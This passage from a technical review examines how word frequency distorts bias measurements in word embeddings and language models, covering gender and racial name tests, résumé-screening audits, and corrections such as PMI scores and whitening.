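Caliskan and colleagues see this as direct evidence of a "masculine default", meaning that English speakers on the internet write mostly about men and treat them as the standard case. But Valentini and colleagues' frequency shift would also produce the results in the GloVe column. The 2022 study has no shuffled corpus and doesn't compare the counts of the male and female reference words, so it can't separate the two explanations.

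The percentages also make the lean look stronger than it is. Of GloVe's 100 most frequent words, 93 lean male, but only 16 have an effect size above 0.5 in either direction, compared with 39% of the top 10,000. Most very common words are words like *the* and *of*, which seem to score just on the male side of zero. Either a small shift shared by all of them or training text with slightly more content about men would produce this pattern.

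Caliskan and colleagues suggest that FastText leans less toward men than GloVe because its web text is from 2017 rather than 2014, and women's representation may have improved in between. This inference is weak because the two methods also respond differently to frequency.

A general male lean can also make a topic look stereotyped. In GloVe, 50% of 965 words related to large technology companies had at least a small male association, and 24% had a female one. Among the 10,000 most frequent words, the figures are 50% and 23%, so the technology words may be no more male than other common words. FastText gives better evidence of a stereotype. In that embedding, 19% of the technology words have large male associations, compared with 9% of the top 10,000, while 9% have large female associations, compared with 7%. An auditor should compare a topic's words with other words of similar frequency,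 not with an even split.

The study's findings about meaning are harder to attribute to frequency. Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent words with clear female associations and the 1,000 most frequent with clear male ones, and grouped each set by similarity. The female groups included cooking, appearance and sexual content, while the male groups included engineering, sport, religion and war. A shift caused by frequency might change how many words fall on each side, but it wouldn't separate them by topic. Across almost 20,000 words, those that people rate as conveying more control also tended to score as more male. The correlation in GloVe was about 0.20 overall, and 0.16 to 0.21 within the 1,000 and 10,000 most frequent words.

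The results for grammar are less consistent. Among the 10,000 most frequent words on each side, FastText has more verbs on the male side (613 to 482), but GloVe has more on the female side (769 to 594).

### Are words for people closer to words for men?

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested the narrower claim that words for people are closer to words for men than to words for women. They compared 30 words for people, such as *person* and *humanity*, with 36 words for men and 38 for women, using FastText vectors trained on 630 billion words of web text. The words for people had an average cosine of 0.16 with the words for men and 0.14 with the words for women. Two lists of personality traits and a list of verbs that describe what people do were also closer to the words for men. The main results also held in GloVe vectors.

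Unlike Caliskan and colleagues, Bailey and colleagues checked whether the reference words differed in frequency. In the *Supplementary online materials*, they report a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the two groups' frequency ranks. The average rank was 35.4 for the men's words and 39.5 for the women's, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.416). They conclude that frequency can't explain their result.

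That conclusion is too strong. The test uses only each word's rank, from 1 to 74, in the combined list, so it ignores how much more common one word is than the next. The figures also imply that a randomly chosen men's word is more common than a randomly chosen women's word about 56% of the time. With so few words, the margin of error runs from about 42% to 69%, so a fairly large imbalance is still possible.

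Bailey and colleagues also argue that even if words for women were rarer, the extra noise in their vectors would have to be "directional" to bring words for people systematically closer to words for men. They are right about noise, but the deletion experiments show that frequency also causes a directional error. Their permutation test, like the WEAT's, can't separate the effect of frequency from that of gender.

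Bailey and colleagues ran a more convincing check for another reason. English speakers sometimes use *he* and *man* for people in general, so they repeated the analysis without *he*, *him*, *his*, *man* and related forms, and without their female counterparts. This also removed several of the pairs with very unequal counts. The effect size in FastText fell only from 0.47 to 0.43, so the difference in counts between *he* and *she* can't be the main cause of the effect.

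The trait words are further evidence for a real difference. Many of them, such as *cantankerous* and *imperturbable*, are uncommon. If the men's words were the more frequent set, GloVe's shift should move uncommon words towards women, yet the traits were closer to men in GloVe too. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the corpus is so large that even *cantankerous* may occur often enough to behave like a common word.

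### Both explanations can be partly right

*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that some of the male lean comes from meaning. The study compared gender scores for about 40,000 words with human ratings of how concrete or abstract the words are, using 12 models that ranged from word2vec and GloVe to recent text-embedding models. More abstract words had more male scores in 11 of the 12 models. The average correlation between maleness and concreteness was −0.085, and controlling for word frequency barely changed it. When the words were split into fifths by frequency, the pattern also held within each fifth.

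Guilbeault and Desikan didn't match the counts of their reference words, but this matters less here than in the other studies. Unequal reference words shift all target words of the same frequency by about the same amount, so they can't easily make abstract words look more male than equally common concrete ones. But a correlation of −0.085 explains less than 1% of the variation in gender scores, so abstractness alone is very unlikely to be why 93 of GloVe's 100 most frequent words lean male.

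The researchers also disagree about what to count as bias. Wikipedia contains *he* more than three times as often as *she*, which reflects how much people write about men. Valentini and colleagues accept this, but want to measure it by counting the words and keep it out of a score meant to show how texts portray men and women. Caliskan and colleagues' masculine default includes both the difference in counts and the portrayal. An auditor should report counts and scores separately, because a reader can't tell from a male score whether a text links a word with men or just mentions men more often.

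Researchers could measure how large each part is by deleting sentences with *he* from Wikipedia until *he* was as common as *she*, then retraining the embeddings. Any male lean left among frequent words would be hard to attribute to unequal counts. The published deletion experiment went from *he* being 3.3 times as common as *she* to *she* being 3.4 times as common as *he*, without testing equal counts.

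### Picking the pairs

Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing reference sets with similar average frequencies, and warn that balancing many words at once is difficult. In Wikipedia, dropping all the pronouns from the usual list removes most of the imbalance. The geometric mean count of the five remaining male words is 1.26 times that of the female words, down from 3.1. With just *man*, *boy* and *male* against *woman*, *girl* and *female*, the ratio is 1.02. These figures apply only to Wikipedia, so the auditor has to count the words in the embedding's own training text. If that text isn't available, the auditor can use the order of the vocabulary as a rough guide, because public GloVe and FastText files list words from most to least frequent.

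With only three words per set, noise or a second meaning in one word has much more influence on the result than it would in a longer list. Caliskan and colleagues require at least eight words per set for their version of the test. When Guilbeault and Desikan tested Mandarin with five gender pairs, more masculine words were again more abstract (a correlation of −0.11 with concreteness). With only the pair meaning *male* and *female*, the correlation reversed to 0.14, because Mandarin texts often use those two words when discussing sexual health. In English, *male* and *female* are useful for balancing the counts, but they have a similar problem because they are common in biology and medicine.

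An auditor can check for a frequency shift without retraining the embeddings by scoring the target words with one pair of gender words at a time. In Wikipedia, *he* is more common than *she*, but *female* is more common than *male*. If frequent words lean male with the first pair and female with the second, the unequal counts are the likely cause. If they lean male with both, meaning is a better explanation.

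## Choosing names for a test of racial bias

Names associated with a minority are often rare in the text that trains an embedding. An embedding can place such names near unpleasant words because both are rare, so a WEAT may show a racial bias that no writer expressed. Choosing names of equal frequency reduces this error. But it can also hide cases where a product treats people unequally because their names are rare, and it often changes what else the names suggest, such as a person's age.

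### Which names are rare

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted 3,757 American first names in reconstructions of the text used to train several language models. They labeled each name with the race and gender most common among people with that name. The table shows the median count for names in each group.

| Text | Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
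| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 1,566 | 5,968 | 21,857 | 28,455 |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 1,034 | 2,142 | 12,138 | 13,593 |
| C4 (web pages) | 16,843 | 41,710 | 125,743 | 163,014 |

Black women's names are much rarer than White women's, but Black men's names are almost as common as White men's and several times as common as White women's. The difference in frequency between a list of Black names and a list of White names therefore depends heavily on the mix of men's and women's names in each. In Wikipedia, the median White man's name is 18 times as common as the median Black woman's, so an auditor who uses mostly women's names for the Black list and mostly men's names for the White list will be comparing rare names with much more common ones.

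### How rarity can pass for negativity

People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other, so rare names can end up closer to unpleasant words and common names closer to pleasant ones. This happens only if the pleasant and unpleasant words in the test also differ in frequency.

### Tweets from 214 metropolitan areas

In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (2022), van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues tested whether WEAT scores show where in the United States prejudice against Black people is strongest. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 2010 to 2014, left out retweets, and assigned each tweet to one of 214 metropolitan areas using its coordinates or its author's stated location.

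Many areas had too few tweets to train a good embedding from scratch. Van Loon and colleagues therefore trained one shared word2vec model on tweets drawn equally from every area. They then made a copy for each area and continued training each copy on 500,000 tweets from that area. They repeated this five times and averaged the WEAT scores. The names and the pleasant and unpleasant words came from the 2017 WEAT study, except for those too rare in the tweets.

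They compared each area's score with five measures of racial hostility. Two came from visitors to a public website, who took the IAT (implicit bias) and rated how warmly they felt towards Black and White Americans (explicit bias). Two more came from a national survey that asked about racial resentment and affirmative action. The fifth was residential segregation. The table gives the standardised regression coefficient of the WEAT score, which equals the correlation when there are no controls. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

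| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Share of Black residents | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

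Without controls, all five correlations are significant, although the largest explains only about 5% of the variation between areas. They remain significant after standard controls such as poverty, education and population density. But when the regression includes how often Black names occur relative to White ones, the coefficient for implicit bias falls to 0.06, and none of the five is significant.

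Three of the five correlations also have the wrong sign. A score that measured prejudice should correlate positively with all five measures, but areas with higher anti-Black WEAT scores had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation. Van Loon and colleagues note this but don't explain it. A likely reason is that the WEAT score mostly measures how few Black people live in an area, since the share of Black residents explains more than half of the variation in the share of Black names. The implicit and explicit scores are averages over everyone who took the test, so they probably fall where more of the test-takers are Black. The two survey measures cover only White respondents, whose answers need not follow the same pattern.

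The loss of significance is weaker evidence. With 214 areas, the margin of error around each coefficient is at least about ±0.13, so a coefficient of 0.10 doesn't rule out a modest real link. The coefficient for segregation is −0.12 both with the standard controls and with name frequency. White people's attitudes may also vary with how many Black people live nearby. If so, controlling for name frequency removes some real prejudice along with the error.

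Van Loon and colleagues also don't prove that the higher frequency of positive words is the cause. They offer it as a theoretical explanation, but their training method could also explain the result. Each area's model started as a copy of the shared one, so a name that hardly occurs in the local tweets would keep roughly its shared position. The score would then depend on name frequency even if pleasant and unpleasant words were equally common.

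### Rare names in language models

Van Loon and colleagues cite Wolfe and Caliskan's study as support, but the study's results are mixed. Wolfe and Caliskan put each name into the sentence "This person's name is …" and each pleasant or unpleasant word into "This is …". They took the contextual embeddings from BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, and correlated the pleasantness scores of non-White names with their frequency.

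In BERT, rarer names tended to score as less pleasant when the test used lists of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. The correlation between name frequency and pleasantness was 0.49. With lists of eight words, it was −0.02. The names were the same in both tests, so the result depended on the choice of reference words. In the other three models, the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.23.

Rarity can also weaken a stereotype. The more common a woman's name was, the more closely BERT associated it with family rather than career (a correlation of −0.55). So an auditor can't assume that a rare name always gets the worse score.

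Wolfe and Caliskan also found that the vectors of rare names change less from one sentence to another. They concluded that the models had overfitted these names, relying too heavily on the few contexts in the training text. Part of their evidence was that rare names' vectors ended up less similar to the ones the model starts from. But Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a programming error in that calculation, and the correlation with frequency was no longer significant after the correction. Rare names' vectors still seem to change less with context, but the evidence for overfitting is now much weaker.

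Language models also split rare names into pieces more often. BERT keeps 62% of White men's names whole, but only 8% of Black women's. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tested whether this difference accounts for unequal treatment. They gave BERT multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as what a person in a story would do next, and changed only the person's name. For each name, they recorded how often BERT chose wrong answers containing particular words. With *Nichelle*, for example, BERT chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing *violent*.

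An and Rudinger then checked whether a name's pattern of errors revealed its group. They could almost always tell Black names from White ones, even when BERT kept all the names whole. They could also tell whole names from split ones within the same race and gender. Both race and splitting therefore affect how BERT handles a name. The results were weaker for GPT-2 and for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Names with the same number of pieces can still differ in frequency, so the experiment doesn't fully separate race from rarity. It also doesn't show that the model treats one group worse, only that it treats the names differently.

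### African and European names

Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus (2026), in *Whose Centre Holds?*, asked whether ordinary words with no racial meaning lie closer to White names. They averaged the vectors of names from South Africa, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Kenya, did the same for European names, and subtracted the European average from the African one to get a direction from European names to African ones. They measured where 180 everyday words fell along this direction in three static embeddings: word2vec trained on Google News, word2vec trained on South African news, and Wiki-News, a FastText embedding trained on Wikipedia, news and other web text.

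For the earlier study *Anchoring race*, 26 people had already rated how strongly the names suggested Africa or Europe. Their agreement was moderate (0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The embeddings matched their ratings best for names from sub-Saharan Africa and Europe, and American names worked less well across embeddings. The ratings confirm that people recognise the names as African or European, but they don't show whether the embeddings reflect what people believe about Africans and Europeans.

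In Wiki-News, at least 99% of the everyday words fell on the European side. The other two embeddings mostly leaned the same way, but only slightly. Word frequency explained less than 17% of the variation in the words' positions. Ohamadike and colleagues then replaced the everyday words with 189 rarer ones. These still leaned clearly European in Wiki-News, but the lean almost vanished in the South African embedding. In Google News, the rarer words leaned slightly African for most sets of names. They conclude that frequency plays a role but explains only a small part of the pattern.

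This conclusion applies to the frequency of the everyday words, but the frequency of the names also matters. African names are probably rarer than European ones in Wikipedia and American news. When Valentini and colleagues made *he* rare, FastText moved words of every frequency towards *she*, while skip-gram moved only the most frequent ones. The new results are similar, in that both common and rare words lean towards the European names in Wiki-News, which uses FastText, but only common words do in Google News, which uses word2vec. Ohamadike and colleagues controlled for the frequency of the names, but a regression that compares words with one another can't remove a shift that they all share. Unequal name counts could therefore explain much more of the European lean than the study suggests.

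### Is rarity part of the harm?

Van Loon and colleagues treat the frequency effect as an artefact and advise researchers to control for it or remove it from the embeddings. Wolfe and Caliskan take nearly the opposite view, calling frequency "one of the composite variables that inform race and gender" and seeing the poor handling of rare names as a disadvantage to the groups who bear them. An and Rudinger argue that unequal treatment would still raise a fairness concern even if splitting were found to be its main cause.

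The two sides want to use the test for different purposes. Van Loon and colleagues wanted to measure opinions on Twitter, but a job applicant who loses an interview because of a rare name is worse off whatever the people who wrote the text believed. If rare names do lower applicants' scores, equalising the frequency of names in the test would hide that harm. Studies of résumé screening are the best way to check whether rarity has this effect.

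### Résumé screening

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, simulated the first stage of hiring with three text-embedding models based on Mistral-7B. They put a first name and the surname Williams at the top of 554 résumés. They then computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each résumé and each of 571 job descriptions, and selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each description. For each model and each of nine occupations, they tested whether Black and White names were equally common among the selected résumés.

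Wilson and Caliskan first chose White names about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black men's names, because the United States has about 5.5 times as many White people as Black people. With these names, the models significantly favoured White names in 23 of the 27 tests. When Wilson and Caliskan replaced the White names with rarer ones meant to match the Black names in frequency, the models favoured Black names in 14 tests and White names in only 6.

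The lists of names complicate this apparently strong evidence that rarity lowers an applicant's score. The appendix gives the number of times each name appears in Dolma, a public collection of 3.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that stands in for Mistral's unpublished training text. For each list, the table shows the geometric mean of these counts and the median count for full names with the surname Williams.

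| List of 20 names | First name | First name with Williams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black women | 0.44 million | 427 |
| Black men | 2.1 million | 3,156 |
| White women, original list | 12 million | 6,137 |
| White men, original list | 12 million | 10,707 |
| White women, matched list | 2.1 million | 1,827 |
| White men, matched list | 2.1 million | 2,358 |

The matched White names are as common as the Black men's names, but almost five times as common as the Black women's. In the original lists, White women's names are about 27 times as common as Black women's, while for men the ratio is 5.5. Black women's names did better than Black men's in 18 of 27 tests and worse in only 4. White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27, but White women's did better than Black women's in only 13. Rarity alone can't explain these results, because if it were the main cause, Black women's names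 should have done worst. The Black men's list includes *Mohammad*, *Ahmad* and *Abdul*, so religion or perceived foreign origin may have contributed.

The Black names stayed the same when the result reversed, so the new White names must have caused the reversal. They are rarer, but they also include old-fashioned names such as *Ethel*, *Mildred* and *Wilbert*, and informal ones such as *Timmy* and *Scotty*. *Elmer* is listed as a woman's name. The models may have marked these applicants down for seeming old or unprofessional. The reversal shows how much the choice of names matters, but not that frequency is the reason.

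Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, compared the effects of swapping names between groups and within a group. Using four embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral, they measured what share of the top-ranked résumés for a job dropped out of the top group when only the first name changed. Switching to a name that suggested a different race removed an average of 32% of synthetic résumés and 25% of real ones. Switching to a name of similar frequency from the same race and gender removed about as many. Even replacing line breaks with spaces removed 28% of the synthetic résumés.

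These high rates don't by themselves show that the models disadvantage anyone. A résumé in the top five can only stay there or drop out, so even random changes in score will remove some. However, three of the four models removed more résumés when a Black name replaced a White one than in the reverse swap, which suggests a disadvantage for Black names. Seshadri and colleagues also found that the favoured group varied between models. In one analysis, Cohere's model most often favoured White women, while Mistral's strongly favoured White men. They argue that general instability may explain part of the unfairness but doesn't change its impact on applicants.

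Other research suggests that unfamiliar names affect models' output, but it doesn't show that the effect is always negative. *Examining the Causal Impact of First Names on Language Models* (Jeoung et al., 2023) reports that name frequency directly affects predictions. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) tests ColBERTv2, a search model that matches each word of a query with the most similar word in a document. Swapping the name in a professional profile changed its score by 11% on average, and swaps with invented strings of letters changed it by 14%. A large change in score after a name swap is therefore not enough to show racial bias. However, Kong used only five pairs of each kind, so the difference between the two figures may be due to chance.

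Kong also tried to predict how 60 names affected part of the score. The names' spelling explained 13% of the variation, race and gender explained 11%, and all three together explained 19%. Because names from the same group often have similar spellings, these figures can't show how much of the effect comes from spelling alone.

The résumé-screening studies therefore support only part of the argument against matching names by frequency. The choice between common and rare names can decide which group a model appears to favour, so an audit that uses only matched names might miss a disadvantage that real applicants face. But none of these studies shows that rarity consistently lowers an applicant's score.

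### Picking the names

An auditor who wants to know what writers believed should compare names of similar frequency. For a hiring product, the main test should use names that applicants have, weighted by how many people have each one. A second test, using names matched for frequency, can then show whether the gap depends on frequency or anything correlated with it.

Existing lists of names don't always represent real applicants. Wilson and Caliskan's original lists are based on the assumption that a population 5.5 times as large has names 5.5 times as common, but the larger population may instead have a wider variety of names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit that draws names with equal probability from published lists of distinctively Black and White names, so a rare name counts as much as a popular one.

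To match names by frequency, the auditor has to count only the uses of each word as a name. In Dolma, *May* occurs 281 million times and *Kenya* 21 million, but most of these presumably refer to the month and the country. *Kenya Williams* occurs only 588 times. It is safer to leave out names that are also common words or places, and to match men's and women's names separately.

The auditor should also check what else the names suggest. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), another résumé audit, cites research by Gaddis on how people perceive names. Within a racial group, people associate names common among highly educated mothers less strongly with that group than they do names common among less educated mothers. Choosing more frequent Black names could therefore change the social class the names suggest, or weaken the racial signal. *Fairness Is Not Enough* also confirmed that the models assigned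 the names to the intended groups, but notes that this shows only that the models recognised the signal. It relies on population data to show that the names really belong to those groups.

For a WEAT, it may be easier to match the frequencies of the pleasant and unpleasant words than those of the names, because there are many adjectives to choose from but few distinctively Black names. If the two sets of adjectives are equally common, a difference in frequency between the names should affect the result much less, and the auditor can keep the rare names in the test.

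## Correcting a score for frequency

Most corrections for word frequency reduce the frequency shift but leave the noise. The simplest correction is to choose reference words that are equally frequent. A score based on PMI largely avoids the shift and shows how uncertain each result is, but it measures only direct co-occurrence. Whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, changes many bias results, but nobody has shown that it changes them by removing the effect of frequency.

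### Matching and balancing the counts

If the two sets of reference words are equally common, the shift should largely cancel out even when the target words have very unequal counts. To match the sets, the auditor only has to leave out some words. Valentini and colleagues proposed matching but didn't test it.

If no suitable words exist, the auditor can change the counts in the training text instead. Valentini and colleagues suggest copying randomly chosen documents until the two sets of reference words are equally common, then training the embedding. They didn't test this either, and copying text also changes the counts of other words. When they copied sentences containing *poor* until it occurred a million times, the count of *rich* rose from about 89,000 to 112,000, because the two words often share a sentence. Copying text about women would also raise the count of every other word in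 it, including the occupations an auditor might want to score.

Deleting text avoids the copies but discards evidence. The auditor would have to delete about 70% of the occurrences of *he* in Wikipedia to make it as rare as *she*. Both methods also require the original text and retraining. They suit a study of what writers believed, but not an audit of a finished product, because the product doesn't use the retrained vectors.

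### Adding frequency as a control

An auditor who can't change the words or the text can allow for frequency in a regression:

score of w = a + b × group + c × log(frequency of w) + error

Here *group* is 1 for one set of target words and 0 for the other, so b estimates the gap in score between two equally frequent words, one from each set. Van Loon and colleagues similarly controlled for the relative frequency of names when they compared metropolitan areas.

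The method works poorly when the groups hardly overlap in frequency. If r is the correlation between group and log frequency, the standard error of b grows by a factor of roughly 1/√(1 − r²), or 2.3 when r = 0.9. If every name in one group is rarer than every name in the other, no name has a match of equal frequency in the other group, and the estimate depends entirely on assuming that the line is straight. This is doubtful for skip-gram, where deleting *he* shifted only the most frequent words.

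The auditor can avoid the straight line by averaging the scores of thousands of ordinary words at each frequency, then subtracting the matching average from each target word's score. If a word leans male by 0.02 and words of similar frequency lean male by 0.03 on average, its corrected score is 0.01 towards female. But this also subtracts any real association that common words share. If English texts do treat men as the standard case, the correction will remove part of that finding along with the error. Nobody seems to have tested whether scores corrected this way agree better with surveys of people's beliefs.

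### A score based on counts

The PMI score doesn't use an embedding at all. It compares how often a word x occurs near the reference words in A and near those in B. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, define it as a difference between two PMI values:

PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [P(x|A) / P(x|B)]

P(x|A) is the share of the words near A that are x. The overall frequency of x appears in both PMI values and cancels out. Using shares instead of raw counts corrects for *he* having more neighbours than *she*. The score also converts easily to a ratio of shares. In a 2014 copy of Wikipedia, *nurse* scores 1.32, and e^1.32 is about 3.7, so its share of the words near female terms is about 3.7 times its share of those near male terms.

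If x occurs a times near A and b times near B, and is only a small part of the words near either, the standard error of the score is roughly

√(1/a + 1/b)

The standard error is 0.71 with 4 co-occurrences on each side and 0.07 with 400. If the two shares are equal, the score is 0, and the 95% confidence interval for their ratio runs from 0.25 to 4 with 4 co-occurrences on each side and from 0.87 to 1.15 with 400. A rare word with only 4 on each side might therefore be four times as typical of women's contexts as of men's, or the reverse.

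The true error is larger if the co-occurrences cluster in a few articles. Valentini and colleagues compare two significance tests for occupations. A permutation test on skip-gram scores, which reshuffled the eight female and eight male reference words, found only two occupations with scores significantly different from zero, while the PMI test found significant scores for most occupations. The permutation test is weak with such short lists, as they point out, but some of the PMI test's additional significant results may come from a standard error that is too small.

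The PMI score agreed with employment statistics about as well as the embeddings did. Its correlation with women's share of each occupation was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe. For the share of women among people with a given androgynous name, the correlations were 0.78 for PMI and 0.75 for the embeddings. When Valentini and colleagues gave more weight to words with precise PMI scores, the PMI correlation rose to 0.79 for occupations but fell to 0.75 for names.

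In shuffled text, where the true score of every word is zero, Valentini and colleagues found no clear link between the PMI score and frequency. But scores in all frequency bands leaned slightly male, and they suggest that unequal counts of the male and female words affect this score too. In ordinary text, the scores of rare words scattered widely. The PMI score therefore removes most of the frequency shift but not the noise. Its advantage over a cosine is that it comes with an estimate of the noise.

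Two details of the calculation can change the result. First, the score pools all the words in a reference set, so common words dominate. In the 2021 Wikipedia, *he* and *his* account for 86% of occurrences of the eight male words, and *she* and *her* for 86% of the female ones. The PMI score for gender therefore mostly measures association with pronouns, while a WEAT gives *daughter* as much weight as *she*. Second, the logarithm has no finite value if a word never occurs near one of the sets, so auditors usually add a small number to each count. If a name occurs 3 times near pleasant words and never near unpleasant ones, and the two sets have equally many neighbours, adding 0.5 gives a score of 1.95, while adding 0.1 gives 3.43.

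### Direct and indirect associations

The PMI score misses associations between words that rarely occur together. *Boat* and *ship* seldom share a sentence because writers choose one or the other, but both occur near *dock* and *sail*. An embedding picks up such indirect links. If a group's name never appears next to *unpleasant* in a text but both appear near the same words, an embedding may reveal an association that the PMI score can't.

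To find out how much this matters, Apsel and Jones, in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, repeated the ten WEAT tests with two other measures in place of cosine. The direct measure is PMI with negative values set to zero. The indirect measure takes the words most strongly associated with each of the two words and adds up the PMI of those they share. They used a sample of web pages with about 67 million words after cleaning. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

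| Test | d, direct | d, indirect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers / insects, pleasantness | 1.02* | 1.39* |
| Instruments / weapons, pleasantness | 1.37* | 1.31* |
| White / Black names, from an IAT | 0.92* | 0.91* |
| White / Black names, from a hiring experiment | 0.82* | 0.54 |
| The hiring-experiment names, shorter lists | 0.63* | −0.18 |
| Male / female names, career and family | 1.67* | 1.40* |
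| Mathematics / arts, gender | 1.20* | 0.45 |
| Science / arts, gender | 1.33* | 0.25 |
| Mental / physical illness, permanence | 0.34 | 1.71* |
| Young / old people's names, pleasantness | 0.88* | 0.56 |

Nine of the ten associations appear in direct co-occurrence but only five in indirect, so an auditor who switches to the PMI score will probably still find most of the standard stereotypes. The exception is the link between mental illness and words such as *temporary*, which appears only indirectly. Apsel and Jones suggest that people may avoid stating this stereotype openly. Because each set has six illness words, a few unusual words could also produce the contrast.

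Frequency may have affected the direct results for race. White names scored higher than Black names with both pleasant and unpleasant words. The test found a bias because the gap between the pleasant and unpleasant scores was wider for White names. Rarity could produce the same pattern, because a rare name never occurs near most of the reference words. Each missing pair counts as zero, which lowers all the name's averages and narrows the gap between them.

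Suppose names and adjectives occur together only by chance. If a common name is expected to occur near a pleasant word 0.2 times and near a less common unpleasant word 0.1 times, its average scores will be about 0.44 and 0.32. For a name a tenth as common, they will be about 0.11 and 0.07. The gap is 0.12 for the common name and under 0.05 for the rare one, although neither name is really associated with either word. Apsel and Jones don't report how common the names were, so it is unclear how much of their result this explains. The PMI score that Valentini and colleagues propose is less prone to this problem because it pools the counts before taking the logarithm and doesn't replace negative values with zero.

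### Removing the directions that track frequency

An auditor who wants to keep the embedding can try to remove frequency from the vectors. Mu and Viswanath proposed one such method in 2018, originally to improve embeddings in general. It subtracts the average vector from every word and finds the few directions along which the vectors vary most, known as the leading principal components. It then deletes each vector's component along those directions. For two directions u₁ and u₂, each of length 1, the new vector is

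v′ = v − (u₁·v)u₁ − (u₂·v)u₂

This is a natural remedy for frequency shift, since Valentini and colleagues found that the top two directions are closely related to frequency. But they looked for these directions in a sample with the same number of words from each frequency band, while the method normally uses the whole vocabulary, which consists mostly of rare words. In their Wikipedia vocabulary, 52% of the words occur between 100 and about 316 times. The top directions of the full vocabulary may therefore distinguish among rare words rather than separate rare words from common ones.

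Deleting a direction also deletes any meaning it carries. For example, if pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, a direction that tracks frequency may also separate pleasant from unpleasant, and removing it could erase a real stereotype. Ono and colleagues object to this loss of meaning and to having to choose how many directions to remove for each model. An auditor who tries several numbers of directions should report all the results, because choosing one after seeing them can easily make a bias appear or disappear.

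Frequency-agnostic training is meant to keep frequency out of the vectors from the start. In the version that Gong and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second program is trained to tell common words from rare ones by their vectors, while the embedding is trained both to do its normal task and to make that program fail. If the program does no better than chance, the vectors no longer reveal to it which group a word belongs to. But the method can still leave frequency-related differences within each group, and it may remove real differences in meaning between common and rare words. It also requires retraining, so it can't correct the vectors in an existing product. Neither this method nor removing leading components seems to have been tested as a way to make WEAT results less dependent on frequency.

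### How whitening works

Whitening keeps all the directions but gives them equal variance. Suppose each vector has two numbers, with variances of 9 and 1. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, mainly because they share a large first number. Whitening divides each number by its standard deviation, 3 or 1, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is 0 because the difference in the second number now counts as much as the similarity in the first.

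In a real embedding, the numbers are also correlated with one another, so the calculation uses the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which holds all the variances and correlations:

z = Σ^(−1/2) × (x − μ)

This version, ZCA whitening, changes the vectors as little as possible while giving every direction a variance of 1. It is meant to remove anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to vary mostly along a few directions. Ono and colleagues found extreme anisotropy in GPT-2, where random pairs of vectors had an average cosine of 0.997. Whitening lowered that average to 0.001 and raised GPT-2's correlation with human ratings on WordSim-353 from 0.26 to 0.62. For word2vec, which was only slightly anisotropic, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.66.

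### Seventy WEAT results before and after whitening

Ono and colleagues ran the ten standard tests on seven models: GloVe, word2vec, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, and versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained with SimCSE, a method that spreads sentence vectors apart. Whitening changed whether the result was significant in 22 of the 70 cases (31%), with twelve effects losing significance and ten gaining it. In GPT-2, weapons were originally more strongly associated with pleasant words than musical instruments were (d = −0.87), but whitening reversed this to the expected result (d = 1.05).

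Eight of the twelve effects that vanished were in the race tests. The table shows d before and after whitening, with an asterisk for p < 0.05.

| Model | Names from an IAT | Names from a hiring experiment | The same names, shorter lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 0.95* → 0.24 | 1.32* → 0.81* | 1.32* → 0.81* |
| word2vec | 0.67* → 0.22 | 1.31* → 0.78* | 1.31* → 0.78* |
| BERT | 0.55* → −0.30 | 1.19* → 0.31 | 1.18* → 0.41 |
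| RoBERTa | 0.48* → 0.60* | 0.32 → 0.51 | 0.24 → 0.54 |
| GPT-2 | 1.24* → 0.57* | 0.94* → −0.33 | 0.91* → −0.27 |
| BERT with SimCSE | 0.50* → 0.32 | 0.21 → 0.43 | 0.22 → 0.46 |
| RoBERTa with SimCSE | 0.73* → 0.93* | 0.86* → 1.07* | 0.65* → 1.04* |

Of the 17 race results that were significant before whitening, 8 lost significance afterward, compared with only 4 of the 27 other significant results. But the race tests overlap a lot, because two of them use the same names. In GloVe and word2vec, the results of those two tests are identical to two decimal places, although one should use 25 words per reference set and the other 8. For the shorter lists, Caliskan and colleagues got 0.72 with word2vec vectors trained on the same Google News text. Ono and colleagues got 1.31, possibly because they mistakenly used the longer lists in both tests.

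### Does whitening remove the frequency shift?

Ono and colleagues didn't measure word frequency, so their results don't show that whitening removed a false association caused by rare names. They say the reason for the concentration in race tests isn't clear, and suggest that it may depend on how the names lie relative to the directions of greatest variance.

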